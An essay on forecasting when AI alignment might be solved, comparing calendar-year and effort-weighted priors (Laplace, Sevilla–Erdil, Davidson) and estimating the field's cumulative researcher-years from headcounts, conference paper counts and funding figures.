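# Counting alignment research effort instead of calendar years as trials

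## Trials and priors based on elapsed time

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Forecasts of when researchers will solve it usually rest on judgements about particular techniques. Another kind of forecast ignores the techniques and treats each past attempt as a trial that could have solved the problem but did not. It uses these failures to estimate the probability of a solution in the years ahead. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. A calendar prior counts each year since work began, while an effort-weighted prior counts units of research effort, such as the researcher-year, which is one year of full-time work by one person.

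Suppose someone knows only that people have worked on alignment since about 2001 and that by the end of 2025 nobody had solved it. That person has 25 years of failure to go on and must decide what to expect. (The field has no founding event like the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual starting point for AI research, so 2001 is an assumption that fixes the arithmetic.)

The alignment problem counts as "solved" here if people can build superintelligent AI agents that do not seek power in unintended ways, and can get the main benefits of superintelligence from them. This definition follows *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025). The forecasts below also require the solution to be a single event with a date, so they do not count partial progress.

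### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method for this comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace. Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) explains it with an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball n times, putting it back after each draw, and every ball drawn is white. The method gives the chance that the next ball is black.

Let p be the unknown chance of drawing a black ball on any one draw. Laplace started from a uniform prior, which makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each white ball multiplies the weight on a given p by (1 − p), the chance of white at that value, so high values of p lose weight fastest. After n white balls, the average of p is 1/(n + 2). This is 1/2 before any draws, 1/3 after one white ball, and 1/10 after eight. If each year counts as a trial, alignment's 25 years without a solution imply a 1/27 chance, or 3.7%,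 of a solution in the next year.

Multiplying the chances that each successive trial fails gives (n + 1)/(n + 1 + k) as the chance that the next k trials all fail as well. For the ten years from 2026 to 2035, this is 26/36, so the chance of a solution is 28%. That chance reaches 50% after 26 years.

### Years, days and the time-invariant rule

The choice of a year as the trial length is arbitrary, and it affects the result because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whatever its length. If a problem has resisted one year of work, yearly trials give a 1/3 chance of a solution in the second year. With daily trials, there have been 365 failures, and the chance of at least one success in the next 365 days is almost exactly 1/2. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calculates the chance of success in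 the first ten years of a project, before any failures. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, attribute the rule's dependence on trial length to the prior. They imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Both have the same data, but before seeing it, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

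A time-based model replaces separate trials with a hazard, λ, a constant but unknown chance of success per unit of time. For a given λ, the chance of no success during a time t is e^(−λt). The prior over λ is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ). Here a acts like a number of successes already seen, and b like a length of time already observed. Observing S successes in a further time T adds S to a and T to b.

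Sevilla and Erdil then require that a switch from years to days leave the prior unchanged. Only a density proportional to 1/λ meets that condition, which is the gamma form with a and b both at zero. Such a prior is scale-free, in that it favours no particular length of time. It also breaks down when there are no successes to observe. Its total weight near λ = 0 is infinite, and failures never cure that, so the formula returns certainty that success will not come. They therefore add one virtual success, setting a to 1. After a time T of failure the density of λ is then T · e^(−λT), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives

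chance of no solution in the next t = T/(T + t).

The virtual success is a workaround, but not an arbitrary one. As the trials get shorter, Laplace's own rule converges to the same formula. So does a much simplified version of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express.

Setting t equal to T gives 1/2, so the median remaining time equals the time elapsed, which is 25 years for alignment. The chance that the problem is still open after 50 more years is 1/3, and after 75 more it is 1/4. This chance falls so slowly that the mean remaining time is infinite, so the median is the figure to use. The formula gives a 3.8% chance of a solution in the next year, against 3.7% from Laplace's rule, so after 25 years of failure it hardly matters whether a trial is a day or a year. The virtual success still matters a great deal, since using half of one instead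 triples the median remaining time to 75 years.

The hazard λ in the model is constant but unknown. The longer a problem goes unsolved, the less weight remains on high values of λ, so the average falls. As Ord shows, these numbers therefore don't imply that alignment gets harder as it ages.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same median by arguing that an observer should expect to find a phenomenon at a typical moment in its lifetime. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* disputes the use of that argument for prediction. Gott's rule follows from the typical-moment principle only if the observer does not know the phenomenon's age. An observer who learns the age has to start from their prior over total durations and rule out those already exceeded. Alignment forecasters do know the age, so the 25-year median is only as good as the scale-free prior behind it. Sevilla and Erdil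 acknowledge this, and warn that their rule is a poor guide when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. His main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of the field. Nobody familiar with research would have accepted those odds in 1956, and the early optimism inflates the later estimates too. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

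He keeps the machinery of repeated trials but replaces the uniform prior with a beta distribution, a more flexible family that has the uniform prior as one member. A forecaster has to supply four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the probability, judged before any work began, that the first trial would succeed. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For AGI, with a year as the trial, Davidson's central value is 1/300, in a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.
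- The number of virtual successes sets how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. With one virtual success it takes 100 failures to bring an estimate of 1/100 down to 1/200, and with half of one it takes 50. Davidson mostly uses one.
- The start time is the date from which failures count.
- The trial definition may be a calendar year or an amount of some other input, such as computing power or research labour.

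Write the first-trial probability as 1/X. With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(X + n). The chance that n trials all fail is the product of the separate chances of failure, (X − 1)/X × X/(X + 1) × (X + 1)/(X + 2) and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, which leaves

chance that n trials all fail = (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n).

When X = 2, this is Laplace's rule. For any X, the chance of success within the first X − 1 trials is one half. It also gives the result in Davidson's central AGI case. With X = 300 and 64 failures so far, the chance that the next 16 years all fail is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure.

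The table applies the formula to alignment, counting each year as a trial, with 25 failures. Its last three rows use Davidson's values for AGI only to show the spread; applying any of them to alignment would require a separate argument.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 25 failures in a row | Chance of a solution in the next year | Chance within ten years | Median remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
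| 1/2 (Laplace) | 3.8% | 3.7% | 28% | 26 years |
| 1/100 | 80% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 124 years |
| 1/300 | 92% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 324 years |
| 1/1000 | 98% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1,024 years |

Under Laplace's rule, 25 failures in a row were very unlikely, so the estimate falls a long way. With a starting estimate of 1/300, they were the expected outcome, so the estimate falls only to 1/325. A forecaster who starts low therefore ends low mainly because of the starting value. Davidson picks his starting values by comparison with other cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build, and he describes these arguments as fairly weak. This is a real weakness of the method, because the starting value affects the answer more than any other input and has the least support.

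Choosing the first-trial probability this way deals with the problem of days and years. Suppose the comparison cases suggest a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. Solving the formula gives X = 181 for yearly trials and X = 2,161 for monthly ones. The monthly version has twelve times as many trials, each about a twelfth as likely to succeed, and both versions give the same forecasts.

### Whether research is a series of trials

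All of this assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success. In the comments on Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, an illustrated summary of Davidson's report, one reader called the assumption nowhere near sane, since it implies that a failed attempt brings the field no closer to success. In this reader's view, the earliest attempts at any invention have almost no chance, and success becomes close to inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Another commenter offered the electric light bulb as a counterexample, saying that Edison found his filament by trying thousands of materials, each about as promising as the last. The first reader replied that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing a bulb, whereas dozens of working designs existed by the later nineteenth century. The reader argued that a constant chance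 may describe a short part of that history, such as Edison's search, but not the whole span of attempts.

Davidson grants that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. A later start time removes some of the error by skipping the years when success was out of reach. He also built models in which researchers must complete several steps, in some versions one after another. These models give a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after 20 to 50 years they agree with the simple model to within a factor of two because, as far as the forecaster knows, only one step may remain by then.

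Davidson's more fundamental reply, in the report's Appendix 12, does without trials. The same mathematics can directly describe a belief about how much total input the problem will take, in years or researcher-years. With one virtual success, the probability that success comes with the nth unit of input is roughly (X − 1)/(X − 1 + n)². Someone can hold this belief without assuming that research consists of independent trials. Davidson expects that other reasonable distributions, given the same prior view of the difficulty, would change his probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits that the argument is not conclusive.

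The reply answers the complaint about independence, but the curve is still highest at the first unit of input and falls from there. With calendar years as the trials, the framework therefore cannot represent a belief, held from the start, that a solution was more likely in the third decade than in the first. Davidson notes that if trials are instead units of research effort, and later years contain more of them, a later year can be the more likely one. The agreement with the step-by-step models also depends on the forecaster having no idea how many steps are left. If AGI needs one thing that 64 years of work have failed to deliver, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If it needs two independent things, the chance is 4%, and if it needs three, 0.8%. Davidson regards full independence as an aggressive assumption. Still, anyone who thinks alignment consists of several separate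 unsolved problems should expect a longer wait than these priors give.

### Unequal years

Davidson calls a switch from years to months a trivial change of trial. It divides the same quantity into smaller units, so the ratio of trials between any two periods stays the same. Switching from years to researcher-years changes that ratio because researcher-years measure a different quantity. Neither the time-invariant rule nor a careful choice of X makes the calendar-year and researcher-year versions agree.

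The choice between counting calendar years and counting research effort would hardly matter if the field had stayed the same size. But alignment has grown from a handful of people to many hundreds, and if it grew by 21% a year throughout, then 2025 saw about 45 times as much research as 2005. A prior based on calendar years counts each of those years as one failed trial. That is hard to defend if solutions come from research, because a year with more research should then have a higher chance of solving a problem that is still open.

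Ord examines whether a longer past still predicts a longer future when the hazard rises over time. The pattern weakens but survives if the hazard grows as some fixed power of time and only its scale is unknown, and it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. The exponential case applies to a field that expands by a constant percentage each year, at least if the chance of a solution is proportional to the number of people working on it. For such a field, 25 years of failure is no reason to expect 25 more. Ord also notes that the pattern can hold for quantities other than time, and cumulative effort is a natural candidate. After E researcher-years without a solution, the scale-free prior with one virtual success gives even odds that a solution will come within the next E researcher-years. How many calendar years those take depends on how fast the field is growing.

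## How many researcher-years have gone into alignment

An effort-weighted forecast needs the cumulative effort E, in researcher-years, and the rate at which yearly effort has grown. Nobody has kept records of either. To estimate the field's size, people list the organizations active today, guess how many staff each one has, and reconstruct earlier years from that list. They count in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. Most of these counts cover AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment and includes, for instance, tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

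### The 2025 headcount

The most detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 70 organizations that do technical AI safety work, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Another 500 or so FTEs worked at 49 organizations in policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. Three years earlier, McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. His exponential fit for 2010 to 2025 shows technical FTEs growing by 21% a year.

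The UK government's AI Security Institute is the largest technical employer on the list, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, the evaluation group METR has 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research have 30 each. More than half of the organizations have five people or fewer, and many of those are a professor with a few students.

McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn profile and publications, then made "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the big AI companies, he used their research agendas and papers. He included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He concedes that these companies may employ many others who work on safety some of the time, and that leaving them out could matter a lot.

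Readers found errors in both directions. The first version listed Apart Research twice, and correcting this lowered the total from 620 to 604. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 in the table, and pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing. But some of the 604 are not researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), by Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, names MATS, Constellation, LISA, PIBBSS and Apart Research as "field-building" organizations, which recruit, train or house researchers. Those five account for 83 of the 604 FTEs, although some of their staff also do research.

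There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. The closest is a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, in which Parmy Olson (2026) drew on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That means a few hundred people, which is too imprecise to replace a list of named organizations.

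### Reconstructing the earlier years

A 2025 headcount alone doesn't give a growth rate. McAleese had one staff figure for each organization and applied it to every year since the organization's founding. His data therefore include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010 onward and 40 at Anthropic from 2021 onward. This overstates the field's early size and understates its later growth rate.

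A commenter who was active in the field in 2015 said the figure of about 50 for that year looked too high, and remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed. He suggested it might be more realistic to assume that each organization started with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size, which is roughly what he had done in 2022. He added that linear growth is the wrong assumption for organizations that expand quickly and then level off.

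His table of staff and founding dates has enough detail to calculate both versions. The last column below compares them with the recollection for 2015 and the estimate he made in 2022.

| | Constant staff since founding | Straight-line growth from one FTE | Recollection or estimate from the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs in 2015 | 56 | 25 | at most 30 |
| FTEs in 2022 | 386 | 158 | 300 |
| FTEs in 2025 | 604 | 604 | 604 |
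| Yearly growth, 2015–2025 | 27% | 37% | 35% |
| Yearly growth, 2022–2025 | 16% | 56% | 26% |

The straight line comes close to the recollection for 2015, but for 2022 it gives only about half the number of people McAleese counted at the time. Assuming constant staffing gives too high a number in both years. The real history probably lies between the two.

Assuming constant staffing also hides recent growth. If an organization doubles its staff, the method counts the new people from the founding year, so the later years show no increase. Growth can come only from new organizations, and those founded in 2024 and 2025 have 107 FTEs, compared with 258 for those founded in 2022 and 2023. The apparent slowdown to 16% mostly comes from the method. Some of it also comes from timing, since the count dates from September 2025 and organizations take a while to hire.

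The 26% in the last column also partly reflects differences in who the two estimates counted. The 2022 estimate included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, graduate students and trainees, while the 2025 table includes almost no such people. Without those 80, the 2022 total is 197, and growth from 197 to 604 is 45% a year. But 45% overstates the growth, because the 2025 list includes organizations that already existed in 2022 and that McAleese had missed.

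### Whether the count is too low

Another commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upward. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he estimated that there were more than 100. The commenter suggested that someone compiling such a list tends to notice people only after they have been in the field for several years, so each new edition adds them to the earlier years as well. If the next revision is like the last, the true number of technical FTEs in 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or about 900 to 1,200.

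McAleese said he revised the estimate because he had added organizations and had switched from assuming straight-line growth to assuming constant staffing. The switch is enough to explain the higher figure for 2016, since the 2025 table gives only about 34 FTEs for that year under straight-line growth. Adding organizations did not raise the 2016 figure, so the revisions are weak evidence of an undercount.

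A count based on a list of safety organizations may be too low because it leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere, most obviously at universities. In a reply to a forum question, *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number*, McAleese himself suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organizations connected with effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early funding.

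The count depends a lot on whether it includes academics. In late 2022, the careers organization 80,000 Hours combined three estimates of the number of technical FTEs working on AI safety that year. One used a database of people known to work on AI safety and gave an average of 196. The second adjusted McAleese's 2022 list and gave 267. The third also included a share of relevant academic research and gave 580, with a 90% range from 125 to 1,848.

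### From headcounts to cumulative effort

Suppose yearly effort grows at a continuous rate g and has reached R researchers by the end of 2025. Then t years earlier it was R · e^(−gt). Adding this up over the whole past gives

E = R/g.

With R = 604 and g = ln 1.21 = 0.19, E is about 3,170 researcher-years. This total includes all the years before 2001, the assumed start of alignment work, but they add only 27 researcher-years because the curve has about five researchers at the start of 2001.

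Since 1/g is 5.2, all the effort so far equals 5.2 years of work at the 2025 level. Half of it came after the spring of 2022, although the field is 25 years old.

A faster growth rate gives fewer total researcher-years. All the curves end at the same 604 people, so a field that grew faster must have been smaller in earlier years.

| Source of the growth rate | Growth a year | Cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|
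| McAleese's fitted curve, 2010–2025 | 21% | 3,170 |
| Kidd's figure for "deployed research talent" | 25% | 2,710 |
| From 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025 | 26% | 2,590 |
| McAleese's 2022 model | 28% | 2,450 |
| From 30 in 2015 to 604 in 2025 | 35% | 2,010 |

Kidd compares his 25% growth figure with applications to MATS, which rise by 80% a year for research fellows and 120% for mentors. He argues that organizations cannot absorb people as fast as they apply. The number of applicants is therefore a poor guide to the number of researchers, but it suggests that the field could grow faster if it had more places.

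Adding up the table directly, without the curve, gives a total of about 3,150 from 2001 to 2025, assuming each organization opened in the middle of its founding year and always had its present staff. That is close to 3,170, but the two figures are not independent, since both assume constant staffing. If each organization instead grew linearly from one FTE to its present staff, the total falls to about 1,730.

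A third calculation uses the figures from the time, which were 30 people at the end of 2015, 300 at the end of 2022 and 604 at the end of 2025, and assumes steady percentage growth in between. This gives about 2,100 researcher-years for the last ten years. The first fifteen years add at most 450, which assumes all 30 people were there from the beginning. The total is therefore between 2,100 and 2,600.

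The estimate of 3,170 researcher-years is probably too high for the people on McAleese's list, perhaps by a third, and probably too low for everyone who has worked on alignment, because the list leaves many of them out. Nobody has measured either error well enough to say that they cancel. The later examples use the figure as a round starting value with a known derivation.

### A wider estimate

In 2026 Roger Dearnaley estimated that 3,600 to 27,000 person-years had gone into AI safety and alignment, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. He starts counting in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, an early attempt to describe how an AI could be built to have benevolent goals. He includes independent researchers as well as those in universities, companies and governments. He counts anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety or alignment as the corresponding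 fraction of a researcher. He wanted the total to compare alignment with other large technical problems, such as making steam engines safe.

Dearnaley got these figures by asking versions of Claude and ChatGPT for rough estimates, mostly based on McAleese's data, with and without further web research. The lowest range he got for safety work was 3,500 to 7,900 person-years, and the highest was 12,000 to 26,000. He then added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research on how neural networks learn, on the grounds that safety work on language models depends on it. The final range runs from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum.

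The models' estimates differed mainly in how far they scaled up McAleese's numbers to include the people he had missed. ChatGPT's estimates were consistently higher when it did its own research, and Dearnaley could find no clear reason why. Some of the models' arithmetic is also doubtful. Using McAleese's narrow criteria, Claude estimated 5,000 to 7,500 person-years, but the table gives about 3,150 even with constant staffing, an assumption that errs on the high side. The narrow criteria also produced a higher minimum than several of the wide ones, which cannot be right if all the estimates describe the same field.

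Taking the extremes of several guesses protects against a range that is too narrow, but it does not make the middle of the range reliable, because the geometric mean of 10,000 depends entirely on the two most extreme guesses. A total several times larger than 3,170 is still plausible once part-time, academic and independent researchers are counted. The estimate contains no independent evidence about growth, since Dearnaley takes his rate of roughly 20% a year from McAleese and reports only that Claude gave him a similar rate for the wider group.

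### What the choice of people does to the growth rate

A wider definition always raises the level of effort. Its effect on growth depends on the history of the people it brings in.

Suppose that in every year since 2001 the list has omitted one researcher for every two it included. Correcting this multiplies both the 2025 headcount and cumulative effort by 1.5, to 906 researchers and about 4,750 researcher-years. The growth rate stays at 21%. A correction for part-time work would also scale both figures by a fixed factor and leave the growth rate unchanged, if the share of part-timers has stayed constant. Under a scale-free prior, such a factor cancels out of the forecast, which is one reason errors in the growth rate distort it more than errors in the level.

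Groups that arrived late are different, and staff at AI companies are the most important example. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects, and leaves out misuse and policy. Even with this fairly narrow scope, it estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model after looking at its output. Most of them are in post-training teams at AI companies, which turn a raw language model into a usable product. McAleese's entries for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta total only 90 people.

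Adding 500 people on post-training teams to the 604 makes 1,104. If nobody did this work in 2015, the field grew from 30 people to 1,104 in ten years, or by 43% a year instead of 35%. At that rate, the cumulative total is about 3,060 researcher-years instead of 2,010. Including the post-training teams raises the headcount by 83% but the cumulative total by only 52%, because the additional people have had little time to add researcher-years.

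Whether post-training teams belong in the count depends on what the problem is. A solution, as defined earlier, has to work for superintelligent agents, so training a chatbot to follow instructions counts as an attempt only if the methods carry over to much more capable systems. Arb Research lists what someone would have to assume to believe they do, including that AI develops smoothly, that dangerous capabilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. A forecaster who accepts these assumptions should count the post-training teams in full, while one who rejects them should probably exclude the teams and some of the 604 people already counted.

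A forecast of when someone will solve the technical problem of alignment should not count policy staff. A law or safety standard may give researchers time or money, but drafting one is not an attempt at the technical problem. Many of the people in McAleese's non-technical figures also work on subjects far from alignment. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs in the table, said that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the governance of transformative AI. If the non-technical figures are included, the field grew from 400 to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025, or by 40% a year rather than 26%.

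In the broadest estimate in circulation, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI, which include the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. The figure is useful for showing how few people work on AI risk compared with other global problems. As a count of trials, though, it combines work on several problems, and solving one would leave the others unsolved.

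None of these counts includes research done by AI systems. Including it would raise the growth rate, as including post-training teams does, because both are recent additions to the field. For human researchers, the main requirement is to apply the same definition to every year. A forecaster who uses a broad headcount for 2025 and a narrow one for 2015 will find rapid growth even if the field has not grown.

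## Papers and funding as measures of effort

Papers and grants are better records of the alignment field's past than headcounts, because a paper has a publication date and a grant usually has a published amount.

Davidson used papers this way for AI as a whole. He wanted the growth rate of the number of AI researchers, but his sources gave only the number of researchers at one date, or the growth in conference attendance or papers. These suggested rates from 3% to 21% a year. He chose 11.4%, the average yearly growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years according to the AI Index 2019, part of a yearly collection of statistics. In his central case, growth of 3% a year gives a 3.2% chance of AGI by 2036, growth of 11% gives 7.9%, and growth of 21% gives 11%.

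Papers grow at the same rate as researchers only if the average researcher keeps publishing at the same pace. The result also depends on which papers go into the count. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, gives 475,933 publications in information and computer science for 2019 and 818,642 for 2024. That is growth of 11.5% a year, almost exactly Davidson's figure. But *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts papers at five leading AI conferences and finds 1,206 in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or growth of 26% a year. (One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true rate is slightly lower.)

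### Two counts of safety papers

Two recent projects counted AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, using a language model to classify the papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to AI safety, to reliability and explainability, to ethics and fairness, or to general capabilities.

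*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) did much the same for 69,290 papers at ten conferences, to study how AI research treats harm to Black people. A second stage removed papers that mentioned safety only as a side note, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 | 34 |
| 2021 | 31 | 126 in 2021 and 2022 together |
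| 2022 | 48 | |
| 2023 | 101 | 160 |
| 2024 | 370 | 580 |
| 2025 | 744 | 1,282 |
| 2026 | 999, without NeurIPS | not covered |

Up to 2025, the first series grew by 109% a year and the second by 107%, so both doubled about every eleven months. The ten conferences accepted 24% more papers each year, but that explains only a small part of the increase, because the share of safety papers also rose, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The rise probably began earlier. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds increasing growth since 2016 and assumes that the spread of deep learning explains some of it.

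The close agreement between the two growth rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both projects sorted papers with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the models only titles and abstracts, and used nearly the same four classes. Silva repeated the sorting on a sample with a Google model. The two models' decisions about which papers to keep at the first stage matched 98% of the time, but their agreement on whether safety was a main aim of the paper was only moderate after correcting for chance.

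The two projects also disagree about the early years. More than half of Silva's safety papers from 2020 are about interpretability, whereas *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, as the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Because there are so few early papers, small differences in how they are sorted have a large effect on the estimated growth rate. If the correct count for 2019 were 18 instead of 9, the growth rate would fall from 109% to 86%.

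### Why papers grew faster than researchers

The technical headcount in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* rose from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose from 48 to 744. That is 0.16 papers per listed researcher in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025. Most of the new papers must have come from people outside the headcount or reflect a change in where people publish, because researchers did not become nearly eight times as productive in three years.

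*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the papers for links to known safety organizations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve. The number of papers with a link grew by about 63% a year, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804, or 113% a year. The search probably missed some links, but not enough to change the overall result.

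Some of the papers without a link are real work by academics whom the headcount leaves out. Others come from a change in what counts as safety. Under Silva's rules, a paper on adversarial robustness counts as reliability if it concerns a narrow image classifier and as safety if it concerns a language model. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 therefore adds to the growth of safety research without changing fields. Interpretability research, which makes up 35% of Silva's safety papers, counts as safety whenever it gives general insight into how models work, even from a toy model.

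The definition of safety also affects which papers are counted. Silva compared the results with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences using a definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification for all kinds of machine learning. Of 1,882 papers they classified as safety, Silva's model put only 27% in the safety class. Growth would probably be slower under the broader definition, since it includes older topics that already had many papers in 2020. Silva based the narrower definition largely on AI companies' current safety policies, and a definition based on today's concerns will tend to include few papers from before people had those concerns.

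Even the narrow definition covers a lot of work that does not try to solve alignment for superintelligent agents. Of the 2,328 papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 34 are about scheming and deception, 27 about agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), 9 about control and 5 about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Together these make up 3% of the total. Adding scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, raises the share to 10%, and also adding alignment training raises it to 30%. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the number of papers went from about six to about eight.

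### What conference papers leave out

Conference proceedings miss a large part of safety research, including workshop papers, preprints, reports, blog posts and anything an AI company keeps to itself. The paper reporting the three-conference count acknowledges this and recommends reading its data as a record of how safety research has entered mainstream AI research, not as a measure of the safety field. If people who used to write forum posts start submitting the same work to conferences, the count rises even though nobody is doing more research.

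The paper count could also rise because researchers split projects into several shorter papers or because AI systems help them write each one faster. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for safety papers. AI help is common enough to matter. Silva, for instance, used Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, revise text and help check code. If such tools halved the time needed for a paper, the same researchers could publish twice as many. Acceptance rates at the three conferences have stayed between 20% and 30%, so the increase doesn't come from reviewers accepting a much larger share of submissions.

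Papers are also partly an output of research, whereas a researcher-year is an input. Counting papers as trials assumes that each one has the same chance of containing the solution, however long it took to write. If researchers began publishing twice as many papers a year, a paper count would double the number of yearly trials, even if each researcher were no more likely than before to solve alignment. A paper count would also miss the effort of someone who works for three years on an approach that fails and publishes nothing, which an effort-weighted prior needs to include.

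Counting papers instead of researcher-years also makes the field's effort look more recent. If the field grew by 21% a year, 17% of all researcher-years up to the end of 2025 fell in 2025. Of the papers at the three conferences since 2019, 56% appeared in 2025.

### Grants, government programmes and company budgets

There is no complete yearly total for alignment spending either. The best source for philanthropy is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of thirteen funders published by Manifund, a grant-making platform. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its projections for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion. Many of these figures are best guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders also give to each other.

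The figures behind the apparent tripling measure different things. Coefficient's 2025 figure is the total of grants in its public database, while the $1 billion for 2026 is what it plans to give to work on catastrophic risks in general. The $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate for a programme that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

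Funding forecasts can also change a lot within a few months. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. The November version forecasts $200 million.

The public record of past grants has gaps too. According to Manifund, Coefficient's database omits a $160 million grant to an organization called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Longterm Wiki, relying on an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million. If both figures are right, Coefficient committed more in 2025 than in the previous eight years combined, though the two totals may not cover the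 same kinds of work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a more consistent series. It distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and its figure for 2026 is $64 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the 2025 money went to AI. The total barely grew between 2023 and 2025, and most of the 2026 increase comes from a new donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who is also one of the two main donors behind Coefficient. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is giving about $34 million in the 2026 main round, close to the fund's total for 2025.

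Very little of the money in these totals goes to alignment in the strict sense. The Corrigibility Research Fund comes close to that sense, since it supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. It plans to award at least $200,000 in 2026, and its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than a hundred applicants.

Government spending is harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a pooled fund of over £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, and nobody has published how much each gave. The figure is a total for the programme, so it doesn't show yearly spending. It also leaves out most of what governments spend on their own researchers, such as those at the institute.

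AI companies mostly don't disclose their safety budgets, so the available totals cover grants and miss the companies, which have the highest salaries and the most computing power in the field. Even a published figure would be hard to use, because the company would have to decide how much of the cost of post-training to count as alignment and how much as making a better product.

### Grants before and after they are spent

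A grant announcement also comes before the research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments, secured in 2025, that would let the safety research organization expand. Redwood's $70 million covers two years. Another copy of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund that received $10 million in 2023 and paid out most of it in 2024 and 2025.

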